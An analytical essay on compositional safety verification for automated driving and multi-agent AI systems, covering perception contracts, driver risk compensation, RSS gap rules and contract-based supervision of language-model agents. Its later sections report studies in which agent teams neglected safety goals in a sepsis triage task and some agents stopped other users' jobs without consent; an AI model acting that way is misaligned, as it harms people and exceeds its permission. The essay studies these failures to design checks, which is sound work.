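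The average did not show that the new version was better within 20 m but worse beyond that, where its error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most of the cars were far away, and errors there also matter more, because the same small error in disparity causes an error in distance nine times as large at 60 m as at 20 m.

One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 after the update, although the test included only pedestrians within 20 m, where the disparity estimates had improved. The detector had also trained on more distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the update raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20.

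A contract with a separate limit for each range of distances could have flagged the update. The old version would have met a limit of 1.15 on average disparity error beyond 20 m, but the new one would not. Although its overall average error was lower, the new version therefore did not refine the old one's contract. Someone would still have had to realise that the limit should depend on distance.

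### Contracts for perception

Sayan Mitra and others developed perception contracts to connect a vision network to a proof about the whole loop. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as working out how accurate the network's estimates must be for the rest of the system to stay safe. For example, if the braking car's planner adds 3 m to its stopping distance, the camera module may overstate the distance to a van by up to 3 m. Engineers don't have to specify in pixels what a van looks like.

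The camera module must meet this limit in every state the car can reach. Those states depend on the planner and on the camera module itself, because larger errors can take the car into states it would otherwise avoid. Engineers can resolve this circularity by choosing a set of states R and showing that the car starts in R and that, from any state in R, any estimate the contract allows leads to another state in R. The car then never leaves R as long as the camera module meets its contract there. Sound circular rules rely on a similar step-by-step argument.

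Such a contract handles many closed-loop shifts well because a limit that holds in every state of R, unlike an average score, remains valid however often the car visits each one. But the evidence that a real network meets the limit throughout R usually comes from a finite number of images.

In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and others used a probabilistic version of this idea to analyse an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways with a neural network called TaxiNet. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, based on how often the network gave each estimate for each true position in a set of representative images. A model checker could then analyse the whole loop. If engineers change the controller, they can keep the table and recalculate how often each position occurs.

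Peper and colleagues note that none of the earlier work examined what happens when visual conditions change. Their method replaces each single probability with a range, and the model checker uses the worst values in these ranges. The result might be that a run is safe with a probability of at least 95%. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to lie within the ranges. If that figure is 80%, the 95% guarantee holds with 80% confidence. They tested the method on a synthetic model and on a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

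The overall confidence can be misleading because, in practice, it is the median of the confidence figures for the individual states. The lowest figure would be more cautious, but rarely visited states have too little data to give a useful one. With the median, the model could fit almost half the states much worse than the overall figure suggests, and the hazard may lie in one of those states, such as a van at 3 m.

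Their model also makes the probability of each estimate depend only on the current state. Suppose a camera that takes 20 images a second misses a van in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing it ten times in a row, or for half a second, would be 10⁻²⁰. But consecutive images look alike, so an unusual colour or a low sun could cause all ten misses.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

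*ScenicProver* combines simulated tests, computer-checked proofs and stated assumptions in a single argument. In its example of a braking car, a radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the system uses the middle value. One assumption is that the radar's error stays within a limit if the car ahead is wide enough. Another is that the laser's error does so if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three values are within the limit, so the middle one is too, whatever the camera reports.

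A proof of this covered 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours of tests, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car would keep a safe distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a guarantee of 91.55% at the same confidence. The method made testing more efficient, but its guarantee still allows a violation in about one case in 18, so it does not show that the car is safe enough for the road.

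The study also does not show how a real network would behave in the loop. It models the camera as a formula that adds a small random error to the true distance, so hard braking cannot make the errors worse.

Replacing a planner can invalidate old test results for the sensors, even if nobody has changed the sensors. In *ScenicProver*, a test result is a probability over runs of the whole system, and a new planner can change which runs occur. So by the framework's own definitions, engineers sometimes need to retest components they haven't changed, although *ScenicProver* lists having to test or verify only the changed ones as an advantage of working with components. A proof that covers every possible run, such as the one about the middle value, still holds after the change.

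A second example, a drone that flies along a wall, shows how a contract can list the wrong condition. The drone gets one of its position estimates from a camera that tracks features on the ground, and the camera loses them when strong wind tilts the drone. The contract therefore assumes light wind. But a real drone of this type also tilts when it accelerates, so its own controller could cause the same errors on a calm day. A contract for a real drone should limit the tilt itself.

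### Which shifts a contract can catch

Whether a contract catches a closed-loop shift depends on what the system changes.

| What the system changes | Example | How engineers can find the problem |
|---|---|---|
| How often familiar situations occur | A new planner stops behind vans more often | A limit that holds in every situation remains valid, but an average score needs a new test |
| The range of a variable in the contract | A new planner stops 1 m from the van instead of 4.3 m | Compare the contracts, provided that the camera module's contract gives the shortest distance its tests covered |
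| A variable missing from the contract | Braking tilts the camera | Test the whole car, or add the variable after a hazard analysis |
| How errors build up | Steering errors below 1° take the car out of its lane | Analyse or simulate the whole loop to find out what error it can tolerate |

Engineers can analyse the whole loop for some learned controllers. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite a study that verified the neural controller of an emergency braking system together with a model of the vehicle. Foundation models, large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks, are much harder to verify. Zheng and colleagues propose verifying the contracts and interfaces around such a model, and the steps that translate its output into a description of the scene. They do not expect engineers to prove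 the whole model correct.

They acknowledge that these translations can go wrong. If the description omits a pedestrian, a planner can reason flawlessly from an inaccurate picture of the road. They also accept that design work cannot anticipate every shift. They therefore propose a monitor that checks the contracts' assumptions while the system runs and hands control to a simpler, verified controller when those assumptions no longer hold. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how well the combination works.

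The monitor needs information independent of the module it checks. In the example at 3 m, a monitor with its own radar could detect the van and keep the brakes on, while one that relied on the camera module would miss it. Engineers would also have to test the whole car with the monitor and the simpler controller included, because each handover changes where the car goes and what the camera receives next.

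## People who change their behaviour around automation

A new planner makes the car drive differently, which immediately changes the camera module's inputs. People adapt more slowly, over weeks or years, as they learn what the car will do for them.

Suppose engineers checked the proof's speed limit of 22 m/s by measuring customers before the system existed, and found that they cruised at 20 m/s. Once the same customers trust the car to brake by itself and cruise at 25 m/s, the stopping distance is

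0.7 × 25 + 25²/12 = 17.5 m + 52.1 m = 69.6 m,

but the camera module still reports a parked van at 60 m, so the car hits it at about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). No component has changed and the proof contains no mistake, but it does not apply to a car at this speed.

In general, let S be the system and E₀ the set of environments for which engineers have proved it safe. Let E(S) be the set of environments in which S operates once people have adapted to it. The proof applies in use only if

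E(S) ⊆ E₀.

Measurements made before deployment describe E(S′), where S′ is the car people drove previously. They can show that E(S′) lies within E₀, but not that E(S) does, where S is the new car. Engineers could write a contract in which the driver guarantees to stay below 22 m/s however the car behaves, but no supplier is responsible for meeting that guarantee.

### Predictions that change what they predict

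*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem in machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if it is the best model for D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Retraining on those data would then return the same model.

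In the braking car, θ could be the cruising speed that the carmaker predicts and designs for. Suppose all drivers of a car designed for speed θ cruise at 25 + *k*(θ − 22) metres per second. The carmaker measures their speed, fits a camera with a longer range, and measures again. If *k* is 0.5, the design speed rises from 22 to 25, 26.5 and 27.25 m/s and approaches 28 m/s, where the prediction is stable. A car at that speed needs 84.9 m to stop. If *k* is 1, drivers always go 3 m/s faster than the design speed, however many times the carmaker raises it.

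Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ is a lower bound on how strongly the loss curves, and β limits how fast its slope changes. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition in the example is *k* < 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

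A stable point can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes problems in which retraining converges to the model with the highest average loss. An average is also the wrong measure for a contract, because if real drivers varied around the stable speed of 28 m/s, about half would exceed it. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, which is false while drivers are still getting used to a car.

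### Three claims about drivers

How far E(S) moves is an empirical question, and people often confuse three claims about it. Behavioural adaptation is any change in behaviour that follows a change to the car or the road, for better or worse. Risk compensation is the narrower idea that people, in Hedlund's words, "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis goes further, claiming that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a fixed target. On that theory, better brakes cannot reduce accidents in the long run unless they also change the target.

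The economist Sam Peltzman tested risk compensation in 1975 on American rules that required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other equipment. According to a review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish research centre for road safety, Peltzman projected accident rates from the years before the rules and found that the rules had not reduced road deaths but had shifted harm from drivers to pedestrians. Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis in 1984 with more variables and also found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

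Wilde's claim has fared worse. Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, found it incompatible with all the accident data examined. Evans concluded that drivers can cancel a safety benefit completely, but that this is not common. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, replied that Evans's seven cases did not justify such a bold conclusion. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, considers the theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure the target level of risk. If Adams is right, the theory is of little use to an engineer who needs to know how fast people will drive.

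Harvey and Durbin estimated that Britain's 1983 seat belt law reduced casualties among car drivers by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes for the increases. The pattern is compatible with some risk compensation, but drivers did not return to their old level of risk, at least in the two years of data after the law.

Evans preferred the neutral term "human behavior feedback", which the website Science Serving Society expresses as a number *f*. The actual change in safety is (1 + *f*) times the change engineers would expect if nobody adapted. If *f* is −0.3, drivers' adaptation cancels 30% of the expected benefit. Risk homeostasis implies that *f* is always −1 in the long run.

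Values below −1 are also possible. Suppose a driver without automatic braking travels at 20 m/s, sees the van at 60 m and takes 1.5 s to brake fully. The car hits the van at 6.3 m/s. Automatic braking would prevent this collision at 20 m/s, but if the driver speeds up to 25 m/s, the car hits the van harder than it did without the system. The system could still save lives overall, since this is only one scenario.

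### The evidence from anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. They are a useful precedent for automatic braking because they did well in tests before they became common.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in which Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment matters because cautious drivers might otherwise choose the cars with anti-lock brakes. Those cars had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

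In Oslo, researchers filmed taxis on the route to the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 s on average, and taxis without them by 2.8 s. At 22 m/s, the difference is about 13 m. The researchers did not assign the cars at random, so the drivers may have differed in other ways.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) found no such adaptation in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. They measured the speed of cars from bridges over four Ohio highways and used number plates to find out which brakes the cars had. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at each site, but the differences were not significant. They concluded that drivers do not adapt to these brakes in real traffic. That goes too far, because they measured only speed on divided highways, whereas the taxi drivers also changed how they cornered and how closely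 they followed other vehicles.

Drivers' knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. In a related telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. In an earlier experiment on a closed course, drivers who had practised hard braking with anti-lock brakes drove faster, while those who had only heard an explanation did not drive significantly faster. This fits Hedlund's rule of thumb that people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure they do not notice. A system that brakes only in emergencies may therefore change behaviour less than one that drivers use all day.

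Accident statistics can also suggest that people have adapted when they haven't. Evans and Gerrish found that, on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts can be explained without any change in behaviour, because a car that stops in a shorter distance leaves a following car with ordinary brakes less room to stop.

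### Drivers who stop supervising

Unlike anti-lock brakes, adaptive cruise control is hard to overlook, because drivers switch it on themselves. The Flemish review describes several experiments:

| Experiment | Behaviour with adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|
| Simulator, drivers with four driving styles (1998) | Higher speeds, shorter minimum gaps and harder braking, with little difference between the styles |
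| Simulator, stationary queue ahead (1995) | Drivers reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without the system |
| Sudden failure of the system, 12 drivers (1997) | No change in speed or gap, but 4 drivers hit the vehicle ahead |
| Closed track, 18 drivers (2004) | Drivers responded to brake lights ahead within a safe time about a third less often |

The 1995 result is especially relevant to contracts because informing the drivers of an assumption was not enough to make it true. The system could not detect stationary objects, and the drivers knew about its limits, but many still seemed to expect it to cope.

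These experiments were short. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, followed drivers for a month in a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using the system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

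*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* repeated the analysis with 29 drivers in three groups. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers in one group were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system, about equally in both halves of the month. So disengagement does not always grow with experience. The comparison with manual driving also has a weakness, because people may switch the automation on when the road is easy or when they want to use their phone.

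In a companion study, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Perdomo and colleagues' theory also covers this kind of behaviour. In their example, loan applicants change the details that a bank's model uses without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, a driver can nudge the wheel, which changes what the car measures, without watching the road. If wheel movements are the evidence for "the driver supervises", that evidence becomes less reliable as drivers learn what stops the warnings.

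### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

Other road users can adapt too. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 unit by crossing first and loses 1,000 by being hit. The pedestrian then gains on average by crossing if the probability that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 1,000. A pedestrian might wait for a human driver who fails to stop 1% of the time, but step out in front of a driverless car that fails to stop 0.01% of the time.

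Using a model, Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" around such cautious cars, which will then move slowly through cities (summarised by UC Santa Cruz). But no driverless car can stop instantly. At 10 m/s, the braking car needs 15.3 m to stop. If a pedestrian comes to trust the car enough to step out 12 m ahead of it, the car hits them at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

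The prediction assumes that pedestrians can recognise driverless cars, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* explains. Robotaxis with conspicuous sensors and an empty driver's seat are now easy to recognise. It is less clear whether people exploit them. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, although Waymo's data show fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers. Some of those people may have relied on the car to stop, or the car may have misjudged them.

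*Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports injuries to test drivers when their cars braked hard. The injuries may have resulted from the cars' caution, but they are not evidence that other people provoked the braking. A better test of Millard-Ball's prediction would compare how often pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count as pedestrians get used to the robotaxis.

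### Assuming the worst

Engineers can try to make E₀ large enough to contain anything people might do. If the braking car can reach 50 m/s, its camera module has to detect a van at 243 m. The carmaker could instead limit the car to 22 m/s, which replaces an assumption about the driver with a guarantee from a component. But drivers could not then use the car at normal motorway speeds, and they could still stop watching the road.

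No carmaker can limit what other people do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway. Nothing the car does can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park.

### Assuming reasonable behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. One rule sets the minimum gap between a car and the vehicle ahead:

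d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the rule assumes that the front vehicle never brakes harder than B.

For the braking car, take ρ = 0.7 s, a = 0 and b = 6 m/s², with both vehicles at 22 m/s. If cars are 5 m long, the choice of B has a large effect on traffic:

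| Hardest braking assumed of the front vehicle (B) | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25.5 m | 2,600 |
| 10 m/s² | 31.5 m | 2,200 |
| No limit | 55.7 m | 1,300 |

With no limit on B, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the road carries half as many cars as with a limit of 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

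A car that follows the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule provably never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than the assumed limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for movement along the road. But if the driver keeps a gap of 25.5 m and the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the car hits it at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h). RSS can then help decide who was responsible, but someone may still be hurt.

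Automation itself could make this assumption false. Mazzae and colleagues describe a track experiment in which researchers suddenly moved a foam car into drivers' paths. On dry pavement, 69% of the drivers did not brake hard enough to activate anti-lock brakes or lock the wheels. An automatic system could brake at full force every time. A value of B based on human drivers may therefore become too low as more cars brake automatically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that norms of reasonable care change over time, so regulators would have to revise the values.

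### Measuring again after deployment

Carmakers can also check their assumptions once people are using the system. Simulation cannot replace this check, because a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may be wrong for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a new planner that occasionally does something odd and confuses human drivers. If the simulator does not model their confusion, it will miss the resulting accidents, even if it predicted the old planner's record well.

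Measuring accident rates directly takes a very long time. If a car caused one death per million hours of driving, it would have a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one. Speeds are much easier to measure, because data from a few thousand cars could show within weeks that many drivers exceed 22 m/s, perhaps before any of them crashes.

Finding out whether the system caused the change is harder. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, analysed police records for 2.6 million cars in Israel. Car models with any of three warning systems had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, other things being equal. After the researchers accounted for parking tickets as a sign of a tendency to break rules, the association remained only for models whose drivers had that tendency. These data cannot show whether the warnings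 made people drive faster or whether fast drivers had bought those models.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines the effect of deployment by comparing outcomes with a system switched on and off. Perdomo and colleagues' original theory does not make this comparison. A carmaker could estimate the effect of automatic braking by activating it in a randomly chosen half of its new cars a few months before the rest, though this would delay protection for some customers.

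Such a measurement supports a conclusion about the drivers and the period it covers. The carmaker has to repeat it as habits change, and people may be hurt before the results arrive. Each car can also check the speed assumption continuously and warn the driver or slow down above 22 m/s. It cannot measure the driver's attention as directly.

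## Systems made of several learned agents

An agent here is a language model that uses programs called tools to search a database, run code or send a message. When a company has several agents work together, each becomes part of the others' environment. They can respond to each other within seconds, whereas drivers take weeks to adapt to a car. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so it is important to know whether a good result for a single agent carries over to a group.

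### Capabilities that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that a system made of safe agents need not be safe. The paper draws each capability, such as reading customer records, as a node in a diagram. Rules connect the nodes, and a rule applies only when every capability it requires is present. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent starting with that set can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. The set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

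The counterexample needs three nodes, u1, u2 and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule: u1 and u2 together give f. One agent has u1 and the other has u2. Then

cl({u1}) = {u1}, cl({u2}) = {u2}, but cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}.

For example, u1 could be the ability to read confidential records, u2 the ability to send email outside the company, and f the ability to leak the records. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can leak the records. This could not happen if every rule required only one capability, because one agent alone could then reach anything the pair could.

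The theorem is compatible with the earlier result that trace properties survive composition, because the first agent avoids a leak only in environments where nobody sends its output outside the company. A contract for the first agent would state that condition as an assumption, and comparing the two agents' contracts would reveal the conflict. So the theorem supports the weak conclusion that checks on separate components do not establish safety by themselves. Spera goes further and says that better component design cannot repair the failure. But restricting the email tool to addresses inside the company would remove the rule from the diagram.

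Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and claims its application to AI agents as the contribution. Logicians know the same effect from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so there is a commercial interest in them. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concludes that agents which are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group.

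Spera examined 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% of the 500 runs from one public collection and 36.5% of the 400 from another). Most such dependencies are harmless, as in Spera's example of a trip to Paris, where booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% figure therefore measures how often a model that ignores joint dependencies would misdescribe what agents do, not how often agents do something unsafe. For the larger collection, an automatic procedure identified the dependencies and two people checked a tenth of the runs. A planned replication on two further collections had not produced results when the paper appeared.

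Once someone has written down the rules, checking a team is easy. A program pools the agents' capabilities, computes their closure under the rules and looks for anything forbidden, in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Finding all the smallest dangerous combinations in advance is much harder, but a company does not need that list to check one team. The check can still miss a danger if nobody thought of the rule that leads to it.

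### Contracts for language-model agents

Several groups have written contracts for agents whose inner workings they cannot specify. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts that cover an agent's tool calls. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A small program tracks the calls and blocks any that would break the contract, so nobody has to trust the model to obey it. Xiao and colleagues supervise one agent at a time and describe the work as a first step towards composing agents' contracts.

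Language models also write components for other systems. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, observe that a component can do everything its prompt asks and still break the system it joins, because the prompt omits what the neighbouring components assume. They therefore calculate the task description. If (A1, G1) is the contract for the whole system and (A2, G2) the contract for its existing parts, the missing component gets the contract

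(A1 ∩ G2, (G1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ G2)).

The new component may rely on the system's assumptions and its neighbours' guarantees. It must ensure that the system's guarantee and its neighbours' assumptions hold. No weaker requirement is enough for the whole system to meet its contract.

Suppose a language model writes the planner for the braking car whose camera module works only up to a tilt of 1°. A prompt only for a planner that stops before obstacles would omit this limit, but the calculated contract includes it. Full braking tilts the car by up to 2°, so if half the force tilts it half as much, the planner may brake at no more than 3 m/s². The car would then need about 96 m to stop from 22 m/s, but the camera module reports the van at 60 m. No planner can meet that contract, so the engineers have to change the camera or lower the speed limit before any model writes code.

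Contracts for running agents are usually probabilistic, which makes them harder to combine. Developers often multiply the agents' reliabilities, as if their failures were independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested that assumption in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which either failed.

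Overlap between two agents' failures matters most when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If each fails in 10% of tasks and the failures are independent, both fail in 1%. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail in about 9.5%, so the second agent would add almost no protection. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

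The guarantee is weak without the assumption that agents fail independently. If four agents in a chain each succeed 75% of the time, independence would give the chain a success rate of 32%, but the individual rates alone do not guarantee any success rate above zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better bound by also measuring how often agents succeed together. In one four-stage system, adding four such measurements to ten others raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2%. The method is sound, but part of the evidence has to come from running the agents together.

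### A team in which nobody checks the whole

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with simulated consultancies and software teams on 12 tasks. The teams achieved business goals better but followed ethical specifications less well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then used five of Anthropic's Claude models to look for the cause and for remedies.

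In one of their tasks, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14, so a program within budget misses at least half the cases.

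The researchers compared a single agent that did the whole job with a team in which a manager divided it among eight coders who could not message each other. They ran each set-up about 30 times per model and scored the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task therefore did not predict its gap on the other.

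Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They used another model to record from the transcripts whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. In the sepsis task, an agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of the basic teams' runs. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task and 16% in the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so even the larger figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

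The remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers did assign those. The table gives the average improvement over the basic team, in percentage points.

| Set-up | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team whose manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with one coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

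The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole program did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It did not make agents test the program more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made their individual decisions more cautious.

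The coders resemble the components in the accidents Leveson describes. Each mostly stayed within its assigned task, and in STAMP's terms no controller enforced the safety constraint on the whole system. But the score measures only one side of a trade-off. A program that treated everyone would catch every case at four times the budgeted cost, so the study shows that teams chose differently from single agents, but not that the single agents chose best. The study is also not an independent replication of the earlier one, since all four of its authors worked on both.

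### Separate agents for separate users

The agents on those teams had a common task, whereas those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user but drew on the same resource. Across 77 scenarios, the study compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message each other.

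| Shared resource | What counts as success | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, compared with the best possible plan | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | The urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

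In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Among the personal assistants, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before that agent ordered in only 47 to 67% of runs.

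Besides working alone, the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every user's request. But missing information does not explain every failure. When the facts about a clinic patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book that patient in time, the agent responsible had all the facts in 57% of cases. More communication did not always help either. Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded in 69.5% of runs when their agents could message each other and in 81% when they could not, though the agents could read shared patient notes in both conditions.

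Other experiments support the idea that sensible individual choices can add up to a poor result. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding a road that would have saved them time. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did.

### Writing contracts for these failures

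Some of these failures have a simple contract. For the personal assistants it could be

G(order → no unread messages),

meaning that an agent never places an order while it has unread messages. Paliskara and colleagues built this rule into the ordering tool and reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the rule, and Sonnet 5 teams in 62% instead of 30%. The tool can guarantee that messages arrive in time, but it cannot guarantee that the agent acts on them. Even agents that had received the request before ordering honoured it only 56 to 68% of the time.

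A shared budget is also easy to protect. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that cap an agent's use of resources and stop it when it exceeds the cap. If the caps add up to no more than the budget, the agents together cannot exceed it. But an agent that does nothing also stays within its cap, so the caps do not prevent inactivity, which was one of the main problems in the large teams.

To use the budget well, the agents also need to know whose work matters most. In the code queue, teams added code in order of value only 19 to 49% of the time. When the researchers told them the order of priority and gave them a lead who announced which item to drop, the teams achieved 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did. So part of what the teams had lacked was a requirement that someone could write down.

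Diffusion of responsibility is harder to capture in a contract. The obvious guarantee is that someone runs the team's program on real data before delivery and repairs it if it misses too many patients. But that guarantee covers the team, and a contract for one coder must specify what that coder will do. An agent that tests its program when it works alone may not do so in a team of nine. The contract's assumption would have to describe the teams in which the agent still tests the program, including their size, roles and instructions. Nobody has a short description of such teams that works across models and tasks.

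Engineers can avoid relying on every agent's diligence by assigning the checking to one agent or to software outside the team. Appointing one agent as safety lead usually helped, but the result still depended on that agent. An automated checker outside the team could instead test every finished sepsis program on patients the agents had not seen, and reject any program that misses too many cases. Its guarantee would hold, within the accuracy of the test, even if no agent checked anything. But if the checker enforced both the 95% target and the $1,000 limit, it would reject every program, and someone would have to decide which goal to relax.

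*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes a similar approach, using proofs about the modules through which agents act. The guarantees hold for any agent, provided that the modules are isolated and the proofs cover every tool. Shared resources need more general forms of composition, so the method does not directly cover agents that compete for one budget.

### No contract found, or no contract possible

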